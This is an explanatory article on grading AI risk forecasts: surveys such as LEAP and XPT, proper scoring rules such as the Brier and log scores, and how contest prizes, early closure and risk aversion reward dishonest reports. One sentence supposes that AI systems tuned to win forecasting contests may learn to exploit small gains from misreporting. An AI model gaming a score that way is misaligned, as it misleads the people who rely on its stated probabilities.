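# Scoring AI risk forecasts with proper scoring rules and betting

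## What AI risk forecasts are and why they are hard to score

An AI risk forecast is an advance estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to reach some level of ability or do some kind of harm. Experts, professional forecasters and, recently, AI systems publish these estimates, which people cite in debates about regulation and research funding. Scoring a forecast means grading how well it matched what happened. Meteorologists do this routinely because they soon learn what the weather was, but many questions about AI take decades to settle, and a few can never be settled.

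Most of these estimates are probability forecasts, which state either the chance, from 0 to 100%, that a defined event will happen or a distribution of chances over a quantity or date. A forecast question resolves when someone officially decides the answer under criteria written in advance, and the answer can depend heavily on those criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers one round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute's repeated survey of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government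 suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The institute ruled that this did not count because the models had already been released.

A single outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 20% was right. If the event happens, that is consistent with the forecast, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. If it does not happen, the outcome fits 20%, but it also fits 5% and 40%. Only forecasts of exactly 0 or 100% can be proved wrong by one event. One outcome can still favor one forecaster over another, since an event that happens was four times as probable under a forecast of 80% as under one of 20%. Testing the 20% itself requires many events that the forecaster put at 20%. Five are too few, because even if the forecaster is exactly right, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of them will happen. Out of a hundred unrelated events,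 about twenty should happen, and forty would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low.

### Four kinds of AI forecast

Some forecasts give a date by which AI will reach a defined level. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey from April and May of that year, the level is artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system would exist before 2100. Assuming that it would, the median expert gave 2050 as the year by which AGI was 50% likely to exist, and the median superforecaster gave 2047. Because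 the 2050 date depends on that assumption, the experts' two medians, taken at face value, give only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

A question like this resolves slowly, and it resolves by opinion, because the answer becomes yes when more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists. It can close early only if the event comes early, which does happen. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI-made solution to one of them in September 2026. Even so, the median doesn't show how much probability the researchers had given to the first two years.

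Capability forecasts predict a benchmark result by a given year, and they resolve soonest. In the same spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the hours a human expert would need. When the survey opened, the estimate from METR, which makes the measurement, was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by December and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

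Experts' forecasts for a programming test had been more clearly wrong a few months earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025 in which the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out below the post that the hard subset had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five solved. Forecasts that can be scored quickly tend to be about narrow tests like this one, which are only indirectly related to whether AI is dangerous.

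Incident forecasts estimate how many harmful events AI will cause and how bad they will be. In the May and June 2026 round of LEAP, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The public gave 35%. In a study that the University of Queensland (2026) announced in June, experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm at five levels, from minor to catastrophic, over the next five years. Assuming nobody acts to reduce the risks, they gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Both surveys use a $100 billion threshold for damage, but the threshold for deaths is 50 in the LEAP question and a million for a Queensland catastrophe. Minor incidents happen often enough to score forecasts regularly, but events as large as those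 in the LEAP question are rare, and a forecaster may wait decades to see one or none.

Catastrophe forecasts concern extinction or mass death, usually by 2100. People in the AI industry tend to state them as one number, "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use the term to mean human extinction and others include the collapse of civilization, so two people who both say 10% may have different events in mind. LEAP specifies the event as an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

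Survivors of a disaster short of extinction could, at least in principle, check whether a forecast of it was right, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Someone who gave extinction a 90% chance would get a bad score if they were wrong and no reward if they were right. Forecasters can be paid only in futures where humanity survives, and in all of those futures the forecast that scores best is 0%. A forecaster who cared only about the payment would therefore answer 0%, whatever they believed.

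### Who makes the forecasts, and what the scores are for

LEAP began in June 2025 with 339 experts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of its superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. An earlier project of the same institute, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), brought superforecasters and subject experts together in 2022. Online platforms such as Metaculus collect forecasts from anyone who signs up and also employ professional forecasters. Scenario writers tell a detailed story, with numbers, of how AI will develop. AI models now make forecasts too.

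People want scores so they can pay forecasters in a way that makes honesty their best strategy, rank forecasters, and decide whom to believe about unresolved questions. A method can work for one of these purposes and fail for another.

Paying a forecaster for honesty can work on a single question, as long as the question resolves and the forecaster will be there to collect. Ranking forecasters takes many more questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a Metaculus contest in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. That lead was tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935), so a whole season of scoring did not settle which team was better. Ranking also requires that everyone answer similar questions. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*,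 notes that people who forecast sports or weather may get better scores than people who forecast rare disasters simply because their subject is easier.

Deciding whom to believe also requires that success on resolved questions carries over to unresolved ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Alexander (2026) accepts that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but he calls AI progress an anomaly because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. In the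 summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance to AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. One such miss proves little, since 5% events do happen, but Todd finds a pattern of misses in the same direction on mathematics, coding and company revenue.

A good record on AI capabilities may not carry over to other questions about AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. This helps a reader correct the scenario's dates, but it doesn't show whether the two writers assign sensible probabilities, because a scenario describes one course of events and a pace is not a probability. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) judged that the technical forecasts in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an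 earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo expects those other domains to matter more and more for how AI turns out. If so, the best records in AI forecasting come from questions that will matter relatively less.

### Why old long-range forecasts are hard to grade

An obvious way to decide whose forecasts to trust decades ahead is to grade past long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser tried this for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), using forecasts made ten or more years ahead, but learned little.

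Many of the old forecasts were too vague to grade. One forecaster predicted in 1964 that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991, but the actual date could fall in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Others were precise but still hard to check. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the two sources that researchers later found had no figures for that year. Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. Someone who gets half of their predictions right has done well if they claimed 50% confidence and badly if they claimed 90%.

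Muehlhauser's remaining complaints are about the design of the forecasting exercises. Without a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend, nobody can tell a hard forecast from an easy one. Most exercises had no plan to check the answers, so the forecasters had little reason to try to be accurate. Almost none of the exercises could isolate which method or habit made one forecaster better than another. Muehlhauser also doubted that the old exercises resembled the forecasts a grantmaker needs. Philip Tetlock's long study of expert political judgment avoided most of these faults, but only a few of its ten-year forecasts had come due when he published the results in 2005.

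The grader's method can add errors. A follow-up study that Open Philanthropy commissioned treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. One 1978 forecast was that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. According to a footnote to the Open Philanthropy review, the study marked the forecast as a failure because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985.

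Current surveys of AI forecasts fix some of these problems. LEAP's panelists state probabilities, and its organizers write the criteria beforehand. When a concept is hard to define, as AGI is, they let a panel of people decide later, which the same review calls the "human judge" approach. This works, but forecasters must then predict the judges' decision as well as the event.

### What precise questions leave unsolved

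Better wording does not shorten the wait for questions to resolve. The XPT had 169 participants in 2022, and by mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could grade them on 38 near-term questions. Resolved questions also provide less evidence when their outcomes share a cause. Todd traces several misses to uncertainty about whether the faster trend in AI progress since 2024 would continue. It did, and forecasts on different benchmarks went wrong together, so counting each as a separate failure overstates the evidence.

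Low probabilities make the shortage worse. LEAP's median expert gave a catastrophe by 2030 a 0.08% chance if AI progress is slow and a 1% chance if it is rapid. If two people gave those two probabilities for the same future and no catastrophe happened, their scores would barely differ, because one had given that outcome 99.92% and the other 99%. The forecaster Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe every year. People who say 0% will have the better record there until the catastrophe comes, which takes 50 years on average. They have about a 60% chance of keeping that better record for at least 25 years.

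Incentives can fail even on questions that do resolve. Sempere gives the example of asking whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. A forecaster who wants the prize should lean toward no, since a prize is worth less to someone who is unimaginably rich. A high estimate of a risk can also prompt people to reduce it, which makes the forecaster look like an alarmist. Asking how likely the harm is if nobody acts avoids this problem, but if people do act, nobody can resolve the question.

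Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the underlying problem as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. The questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, while those that resolve quickly may have little to do with catastrophe. They propose a portfolio of both kinds, hoping each will make up for the other's weaknesses.

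## Proper scoring rules, and how prizes and rankings can spoil them

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number, which can serve as a grade or a payment. A rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe, and strictly proper if they expect a worse score from every other report. The expected score is based on the forecaster's own probability, so someone who thinks an event has a 3% chance gives a weight of 3% to the score they would get if it happened and 97% to the score they would get if it did not.

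The simplest rule, which awards forecasters the probability they gave to what happened, is not proper. Under this rule, a forecast of 80% earns 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it does not. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, uses the example of a fair die. The chance of a six is about 17%, and a forecaster who says so earns 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% earns 0.80. In general, someone who believes p and reports r expects pr + (1 − p)(1 − r), which equals (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r. This is linear in r, so the best report is 100% if p is above one half and 0% if it is below. Forecasters who gave an AI catastrophe a 0.38%, 3% or 40% chance would all get their highest expected score by reporting zero.

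### Why the Brier and log scores reward honesty

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. A forecaster who believes p and reports r expects a penalty of (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p. The expected penalty is therefore p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which expands to r² − 2pr + p, or equivalently (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The term p(1 − p) depends only on the belief, so changing the report doesn't affect it. The term (r − p)² is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise. Someone who believes 3% and says 10% therefore adds 0.0049 to their expected penalty.

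The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports r expects a score of p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). This curve peaks where its slope is zero, so p/r = (1 − p)/(1 − r), which simplifies to r = p. The curve rises until r reaches p and falls afterward, so reporting p gives the highest expected score. In the die example, reporting 17% gives an expected score of −0.45, reporting 5% gives −0.54, and reporting 30% gives −0.50.

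Many other rules have this property, and any convex curve G, meaning one that bends upward like a bowl, can be used to build one. The curve is drawn over probabilities from 0 to 1, and a forecaster who reports r is scored using the tangent to the curve at r. The score is the tangent's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it does not, with higher scores better. Because the tangent is a straight line, a forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a score equal to the tangent's height at p. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so this expected score is at most G(p), which is what the forecaster expects from honestly reporting p. The curve −p(1 − p) gives the Brier score with its sign reversed, and p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) gives the log score.

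Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove that every convex curve gives a proper rule, for forecasts of almost any kind. They also prove that every proper rule comes from a convex curve, apart from some irregular cases. If the curve has straight stretches, the rule is proper but not strictly proper. One such rule gives a point whenever the outcome that the forecaster called more likely happens. An honest forecast gets the best expected score under this rule, but forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score.

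### From rain forecasts to a general theory

The problem came from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that graded forecasters would start "hedging" or "playing the system" instead of saying what they expected. He illustrated his score with ten real rain forecasts, which received a penalty of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and one who used a long-run average of 20% would have scored 0.44. Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice what they would be if he had counted only the error for rain.

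The log score came from the statistician I. J. Good. His 1952 paper *Rational Decisions* (reprinted as Good, 1992) suggested a way to encourage accurate probability estimates and connected it with information theory. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy found the link between proper rules and convex curves in 1956 for questions with a finite number of outcomes. In 1971, Savage used proper rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. If a payment makes honesty the best policy, an observer can learn what someone believes from what they report. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) extended the theory to outcomes of any type, including quantities such as benchmark scores.

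### Scoring a forecast of a quantity

A forecast of a benchmark score assigns probabilities to many possible results. The continuous ranked probability score, which Matheson and Winkler introduced in 1976, grades the whole distribution. For every possible threshold, the forecast implies a probability that the result will be no higher than that threshold. The score adds up the Brier penalties for these yes-or-no forecasts across all thresholds.

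Suppose an AI system scores 50 on a test that runs from 0 to 100. One forecaster had given equal chances to 20 and 40. At each threshold between 20 and 40, the forecast implied a 50% chance that the result would be no higher. It was higher, so the Brier penalty is 0.25 per point, or 5 over the 20 points. Between 40 and 50, the forecast implied certainty that the result would be no higher, so the penalty is 1 per point, or 10. The total is 15. A forecaster who had predicted exactly 30 gets a penalty of 20, the distance by which they missed, and one who had given equal chances to 10 and 50 gets 10. All three forecasts average 30, but the forecasters who expressed more uncertainty get smaller penalties because the result was far from 30.

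The penalty is in the same units as the benchmark, so it is easy to read. The median expert forecast 14% for LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026. Treated as a single-number prediction, that forecast gets a penalty of at least 19 percentage points, because a model soon reached 33%. The log score also works for quantities. It uses the height of the forecast's probability curve at the actual result, so it gives no credit for a near miss. If the result is 50, a forecaster who put all their probability on 48 to 49 scores as badly as one who put it all on 4 to 5.

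Some natural-looking scoring rules for forecasts of quantities are improper. One such rule penalizes a forecast by the average squared distance between its possible values and the actual result. Gneiting and Raftery show that under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their mean as if it were certain, which hides their uncertainty.

### The two scores on a small probability

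In the XPT, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two forecasts would earn these scores:

| | Forecast of 3% | Forecast of 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it does not happen | 0.0009 | 0.00001 |
| Brier score if it happens | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Log score if it does not happen | −0.030 | −0.004 |
| Log score if it happens | −3.51 | −5.57 |

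The scores would be the same for any other event to which two people gave those chances.

The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave to it. If the event happens, the ratio is 0.03/0.0038, or about 7.9, in favor of the 3% forecast. If it does not, the ratio is 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03, in favor of the 0.38% forecast. Telling the two forecasters apart therefore takes many questions.

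The Brier score is much less sensitive than the log score to differences between small probabilities. Suppose the right probability is 3% and someone forecasts 0.38%. On average this adds 0.0007 to their Brier penalty, the same as forecasting 47.4% when 50% is right, because the added penalty depends only on the size of the gap. The log score penalizes the first error about 26 times as heavily as the second.

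Which treatment is better depends on what people will do with the forecast. A precaution is worth taking if the chance of harm is above some threshold, which depends on what the precaution costs and how much it would save. Gneiting and Raftery explain that a proper score for a yes-or-no question is in effect a weighted sum of the losses from such decisions over all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives a threshold q the weight 1/(q(1 − q)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. The log score is therefore a better match for decisions about catastrophes, where the threshold for acting can be low. For example, a government that would act at 1% would act on the experts' forecast but not on the superforecasters'.

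The log score's drawback is that its penalty has no limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can raise their average. According to Metaculus, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by only 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if they are wrong. The platform therefore accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. This restriction matters for catastrophe questions, because someone who believes the probability is 0.01% has to report ten times that. An organizer who pays forecasters by the log score also can't promise that nobody will owe money.

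Forecasters get their best expected score under any strictly proper rule by reporting their true beliefs, but the choice of rule can change who ranks higher. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 70% and two forecasts, 90% and 51%. On average, the 51% forecast does better under the Brier score, while the 90% forecast does better under the spherical score, which is also strictly proper.

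### How a prize for the winner rewards exaggeration

A proper scoring rule guarantees honest forecasts only if forecasters aim for the best expected score. Most contests give a prize or title to whoever scores best, and maximizing the chance of winning is a different goal.

Witkowski and colleagues give an example of a contest in which only the forecaster with the better score wins a prize. Two forecasters, here called Anna and Ben, believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance, respectively. If both report honestly, Anna wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. She therefore has a reason to exaggerate, even though doing so raises her expected Brier penalty from 0.16 to 0.18.

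On rare events, the same incentive pushes forecasts down. A forecaster who believes the probability is 3% and competes against a rival who reports 0.38% expects to win 3% of the time by reporting 3% and 97% of the time by reporting 0.3%. A single-prize contest on AI catastrophes would therefore reward forecasters for reporting less risk than they believe there is.

People do play contests this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He told Kaggle that he had modeled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Organizers cannot fix the problem by changing the formula for choosing the winner. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine who wins.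 Such a contest has a finite number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest report must do as well as the honest one.

How much a forecaster can gain by distorting forecasts depends on the number of questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) simulates a five-question tournament in which a forecaster who knows the true probability distributions plays against 30 others. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten or more questions, distorting one forecast helped much less. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, some skilled forecasters changed their answer at random to 0% or 100% on the question closest to 50%. They reached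 the top five more often than any other group, while honest skilled forecasters reached it least often, even less often than unskilled ones.

Superforecaster status is also a prize of this sort, since it brings prestige and, in the original project, travel to a conference. Those tournaments had many more than ten questions, which weakens the incentive.

Exaggeration can also help the people who use the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Lichtendahl and others in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. Averages tend not to be extreme enough, and exaggeration offsets this. But an organizer can make the same correction afterward. The better methods of combining forecasts already do this, and they can also take advantage of honest reports.

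### Questions that close early

Many AI questions ask whether something will happen before a deadline. They close as soon as it happens, or at the deadline if it doesn't. This difference in closing times can spoil a proper score even for a forecaster who doesn't care about prizes.

Sempere and Lawsen found that the scoring on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. The site averages a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days when the question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks into a one-year question, and otherwise will not happen. A forecaster reports r for the first two weeks and then, if nothing has happened, 0% for the rest of the year. If the event happens, the question closes and the early forecast makes up the entire score. If it does not, the early forecast counts for only 2 of the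 52 weeks. The expected penalty is 0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r², which is smallest when r is about 74%, even though the forecaster believes the chance is 10%.

The distortion grows as the early period gets shorter. With a 1% chance that the event happens on the first day of a two-year question, the best report is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86% because they mistakenly entered 1% as 1 in their formula.) They add that the same error would have affected a question about nuclear war at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, when accurate probabilities would have been most valuable. A question about a sudden AI catastrophe has the same structure, so the scoring error would inflate the estimated risk, whereas a single prize for the best score would shrink it.

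The solution is to set the weight of every day in advance. If the event in a one-year question happens after two weeks, the score for those two weeks should count for 2/52 of the total, as it would have if nothing had happened. The expected penalty is then 2/52 of an ordinary Brier penalty, so honest forecasts again have the best expected score. Metaculus does this by giving forecasters zero for the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close. New users find it odd that they get a small score for being right early.

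Good Judgment Open does not seem to have made the change. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated in June 2024, the site averages the daily Brier scores, subtracts the crowd's median score and multiplies the result by the share of "possible days" on which the forecaster had a forecast in place. Questions about whether something will happen before a date generally close once it happens. The flaw remains unless the possible days include those after an early close.

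Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the problem during the original IARPA tournament, but other participants voted against fixing it. Its superforecasters' platform uses a proper rule. The flaw still affects how to read the tournament's results, because it can reward extreme forecasts. If an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and none afterward, an early forecast of 75% gets the best expected score. A well-known finding of the tournament was that pushing combined forecasts toward 0 or 100% improves them, and some of that improvement may have come from the rule. Sempere and Lawsen think the effect was probably small. The superforecasters' median forecast was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team's, too large a lead for the flaw to explain.

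Other multipliers that depend on the outcome cause similar problems. Meteorologists often divide a forecaster's improvement over a simple reference forecast by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have made. The result, called a skill score, lets them compare performance on easy and hard questions. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the benefit of dishonest forecasting shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

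### Relative scores and the choice of questions

A proper scoring rule stays proper when you subtract other people's scores, because a forecaster has no control over them. Metaculus grades forecasters by a Peer score, which is the average difference between their log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. The Peer scores on each question add up to zero. Forecasters maximize their expected Peer score by reporting what they believe.

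The prize formula weakens this guarantee. Metaculus adds up each forecaster's Peer scores over a tournament and, if the total is positive, awards prize money in proportion to its square. The average of a squared total is the square of the average total plus its variance, so a forecaster can win more on average by making their total more variable. This matters little to someone who expects a large total, because any drop in their average total then reduces their prize more. Metaculus says the method is effectively proper for the top quarter of forecasters if there are enough independent questions, and that those with totals near zero could win slightly more by exaggerating. AI questions are often not independent, though Metaculus reduces the weight of questions it judges highly correlated.

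Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. A 50% question, for example, has an expected score of 0.25, which would worsen their average. Adding scores up instead of averaging them removes this incentive, but it gives forecasters a reason to copy the crowd's average on questions they know nothing about, because that average always has a Brier score at least as good as the average member's. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions for this reason.

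Relative scoring also penalizes people for sharing what they know. In 2020, Metaculus ran a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes. After few people forecast in the first round, the organizers required each participant to publish at least three comments in later rounds. One of the site's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that they had started commenting less, especially when money was at stake. Fewer comments are a loss to anyone who wants to understand AI risk, since the reasons behind a forecast can be more useful than the number.

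### Forecasters who dislike risk

Even paying forecasters directly by a proper score assumes that they care only about their average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an analyst who earns 100 × (1 − Brier score) and believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% earns 75 whatever happens. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50% to get the certain payment.

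Risk aversion therefore pulls forecasts toward 50%, which makes small probabilities look larger. Suppose that two forecasters value money by its square root, so that 100 is worth only twice as much to them as 25, and that they have no other money. Under the same payment rule, the one who believes the probability is 3% does best to report about 7.5%, and the one who believes it is 0.38% does best to report about 1.9%, so an eightfold difference in their beliefs would appear as a fourfold difference in their reports.

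If the organizer knows exactly how a forecaster feels about risk, they can adjust the payments so that honesty is best again, and Liu and Saona work out how for one standard model of risk aversion. Without that knowledge, the organizer needs a rule that works for every degree of risk aversion. In the same model, such a rule can hardly do more than pay extra if the outcome that the forecaster called likelier occurs, so it pays the same for a forecast of 3% as for one of 0.38%.

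Organizers can avoid the problem by paying forecasters in chances to win a fixed prize. Even people who dislike risk prefer a higher chance of winning to a lower one, so they should want only to maximize that chance.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues use this idea to fix the incentives in contests with a single prize. In their Event Lotteries Forecasting mechanism (ELF), each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of winning. The organizer then adds 1/n times the difference between the forecaster's score and the average score of the others, using a proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier score. The chances always add up to one. Each forecaster's chance of winning rises linearly with their proper score, so they maximize it by forecasting honestly.

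If Anna and Ben enter this lottery with honest forecasts of 80% and 90%, Anna wins with probability 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it does not. She believes the event is 80% likely, so she puts her overall chance of winning at 50.5%. Reporting 95% instead would lower that chance to about 49.4%, so she no longer gains by exaggerating.

The drawback is that skill barely affects who wins. The best forecaster always has the highest chance of winning, but in a field of n forecasters nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, which is 2% when n is 100. For a single event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other contest in which honest forecasting is the best strategy is better at picking the more accurate forecaster.

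They get around this limit with a second mechanism, I-ELF, which holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the probability that the best forecaster wins approaches 100%. Under I-ELF, honest reporting is the best strategy only if learning about one event would not change a forecaster's view of the others, which is rarely true of AI questions. ELF rewards honest reporting on related questions too, but it is poor at identifying the best forecaster.

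Both mechanisms also need a bounded score, which rules out the log score. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, no contest that rewards honest forecasting can always give forecasters with higher expected log scores better chances of winning. An organizer interested in rare events would probably have to use something like the Brier score. If two people forecast 3% and 0.38% in an ELF contest that uses the Brier score, and the event doesn't happen, their chances of winning are 49.96% and 50.04%.

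### Whether more questions make ordinary contests honest

Organizers rarely use these lotteries. Most still give the prize to the forecaster with the highest total score, partly because many people believe forecasters will be roughly honest if there are enough questions. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that this belief is false in general.

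In their counterexample, every event has either a 90% or a 10% chance of happening. One contestant knows which, and the rest believe 50% for every event. If the others report something close to 50%, the informed contestant has a better chance of winning by reporting 70% instead of 90%, and 30% instead of 10%. Against rivals at exactly 50%, a contestant who reports 90% and 10% wins only if more than 70% of the events turn out the more likely way, while one who reports 70% and 30% wins if more than 60% do. The cautious report therefore has a worse expected score but a better chance of winning. Adding more events does not make the honest report any better than the cautious one.

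However, this caution raises the chance of winning only slightly. With 32 events and rivals who report exactly 50%, an honest report wins about 99.9% of the time, and a cautious one wins slightly more often. A contestant who cares at all about accuracy could ignore the difference. The result is most troubling for AI systems that developers train or tune to win contests, since they may learn to exploit even very small advantages.

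Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will report approximately what they believe if each is unsure what the other will report and neither is too confident of winning. The distortion shrinks slowly as the number of events grows. But more events also make it clearer who is better, and once one contestant is far ahead the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee therefore suits contests of moderate length between well-matched forecasters. With several strong contestants, Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to return, because each has to beat the best of the others, not just a typical rival. They suggest that organizers reveal less on the leaderboard, so that contestants don't know whether they are far ahead or far behind.

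They also conjecture that the ordinary contest will still usually pick one of the best forecasters, even when the reports are dishonest. If so, a leaderboard could be useful for deciding whom to hire even if the reported probabilities are unreliable.

A newer proposal tries to reduce the role of luck. Exaggeration can win a contest because a single yes-or-no outcome is a noisy sign of the true probability, so a contestant who makes extreme forecasts sometimes gets lucky. *WOMAC* (2025) proves that if organizers could score forecasts against the true probability instead of the outcome, then under a wide range of beliefs each contestant would do best to forecast honestly when the others do. Since nobody knows the true probability, the mechanism estimates it from the contestants' own forecasts, and any error they share carries over into the estimate. If most of them underestimate AI progress,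 as the best forecasters have done, a contestant who predicts it correctly could lose points.

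## Scoring forecasts of when something will happen

A forecast of when something will happen spreads probability over the years in which it could happen, and may leave some for the possibility that it never will. Once the event occurs, a grader can score that distribution like any other. For most of the AI milestones people argue about, a grader knows only that the event has not happened yet. Statisticians call the dates of such events censored.

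In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) worked out how to score forecasts when the date is censored. They work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, whose flood models forecast seven days ahead. More than 81% of the time, the rivers they studied did not reach even the minor flood level within those seven days. Under their method, the grader fixes a grading date in advance and keeps to it whatever happens.

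### Scoring "not yet"

Suppose that at the start of 2026 two forecasters, A and B, gave these probabilities for the arrival of an AI milestone:

| | During 2026 | During 2027 | During 2028 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 85% |

If 2026 ends without the milestone, the grader can score each forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to "not yet". A scores ln 0.70 = −0.357 and B scores ln 0.95 = −0.051. The likelihood ratio, 0.95/0.70 = 1.36, is weak evidence in favor of B. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favor B by only 58 to 42. The scores don't depend on what either forecaster said about later years. A would have scored −0.357 whether the remaining 70% was on 2027 or on the year 3000.

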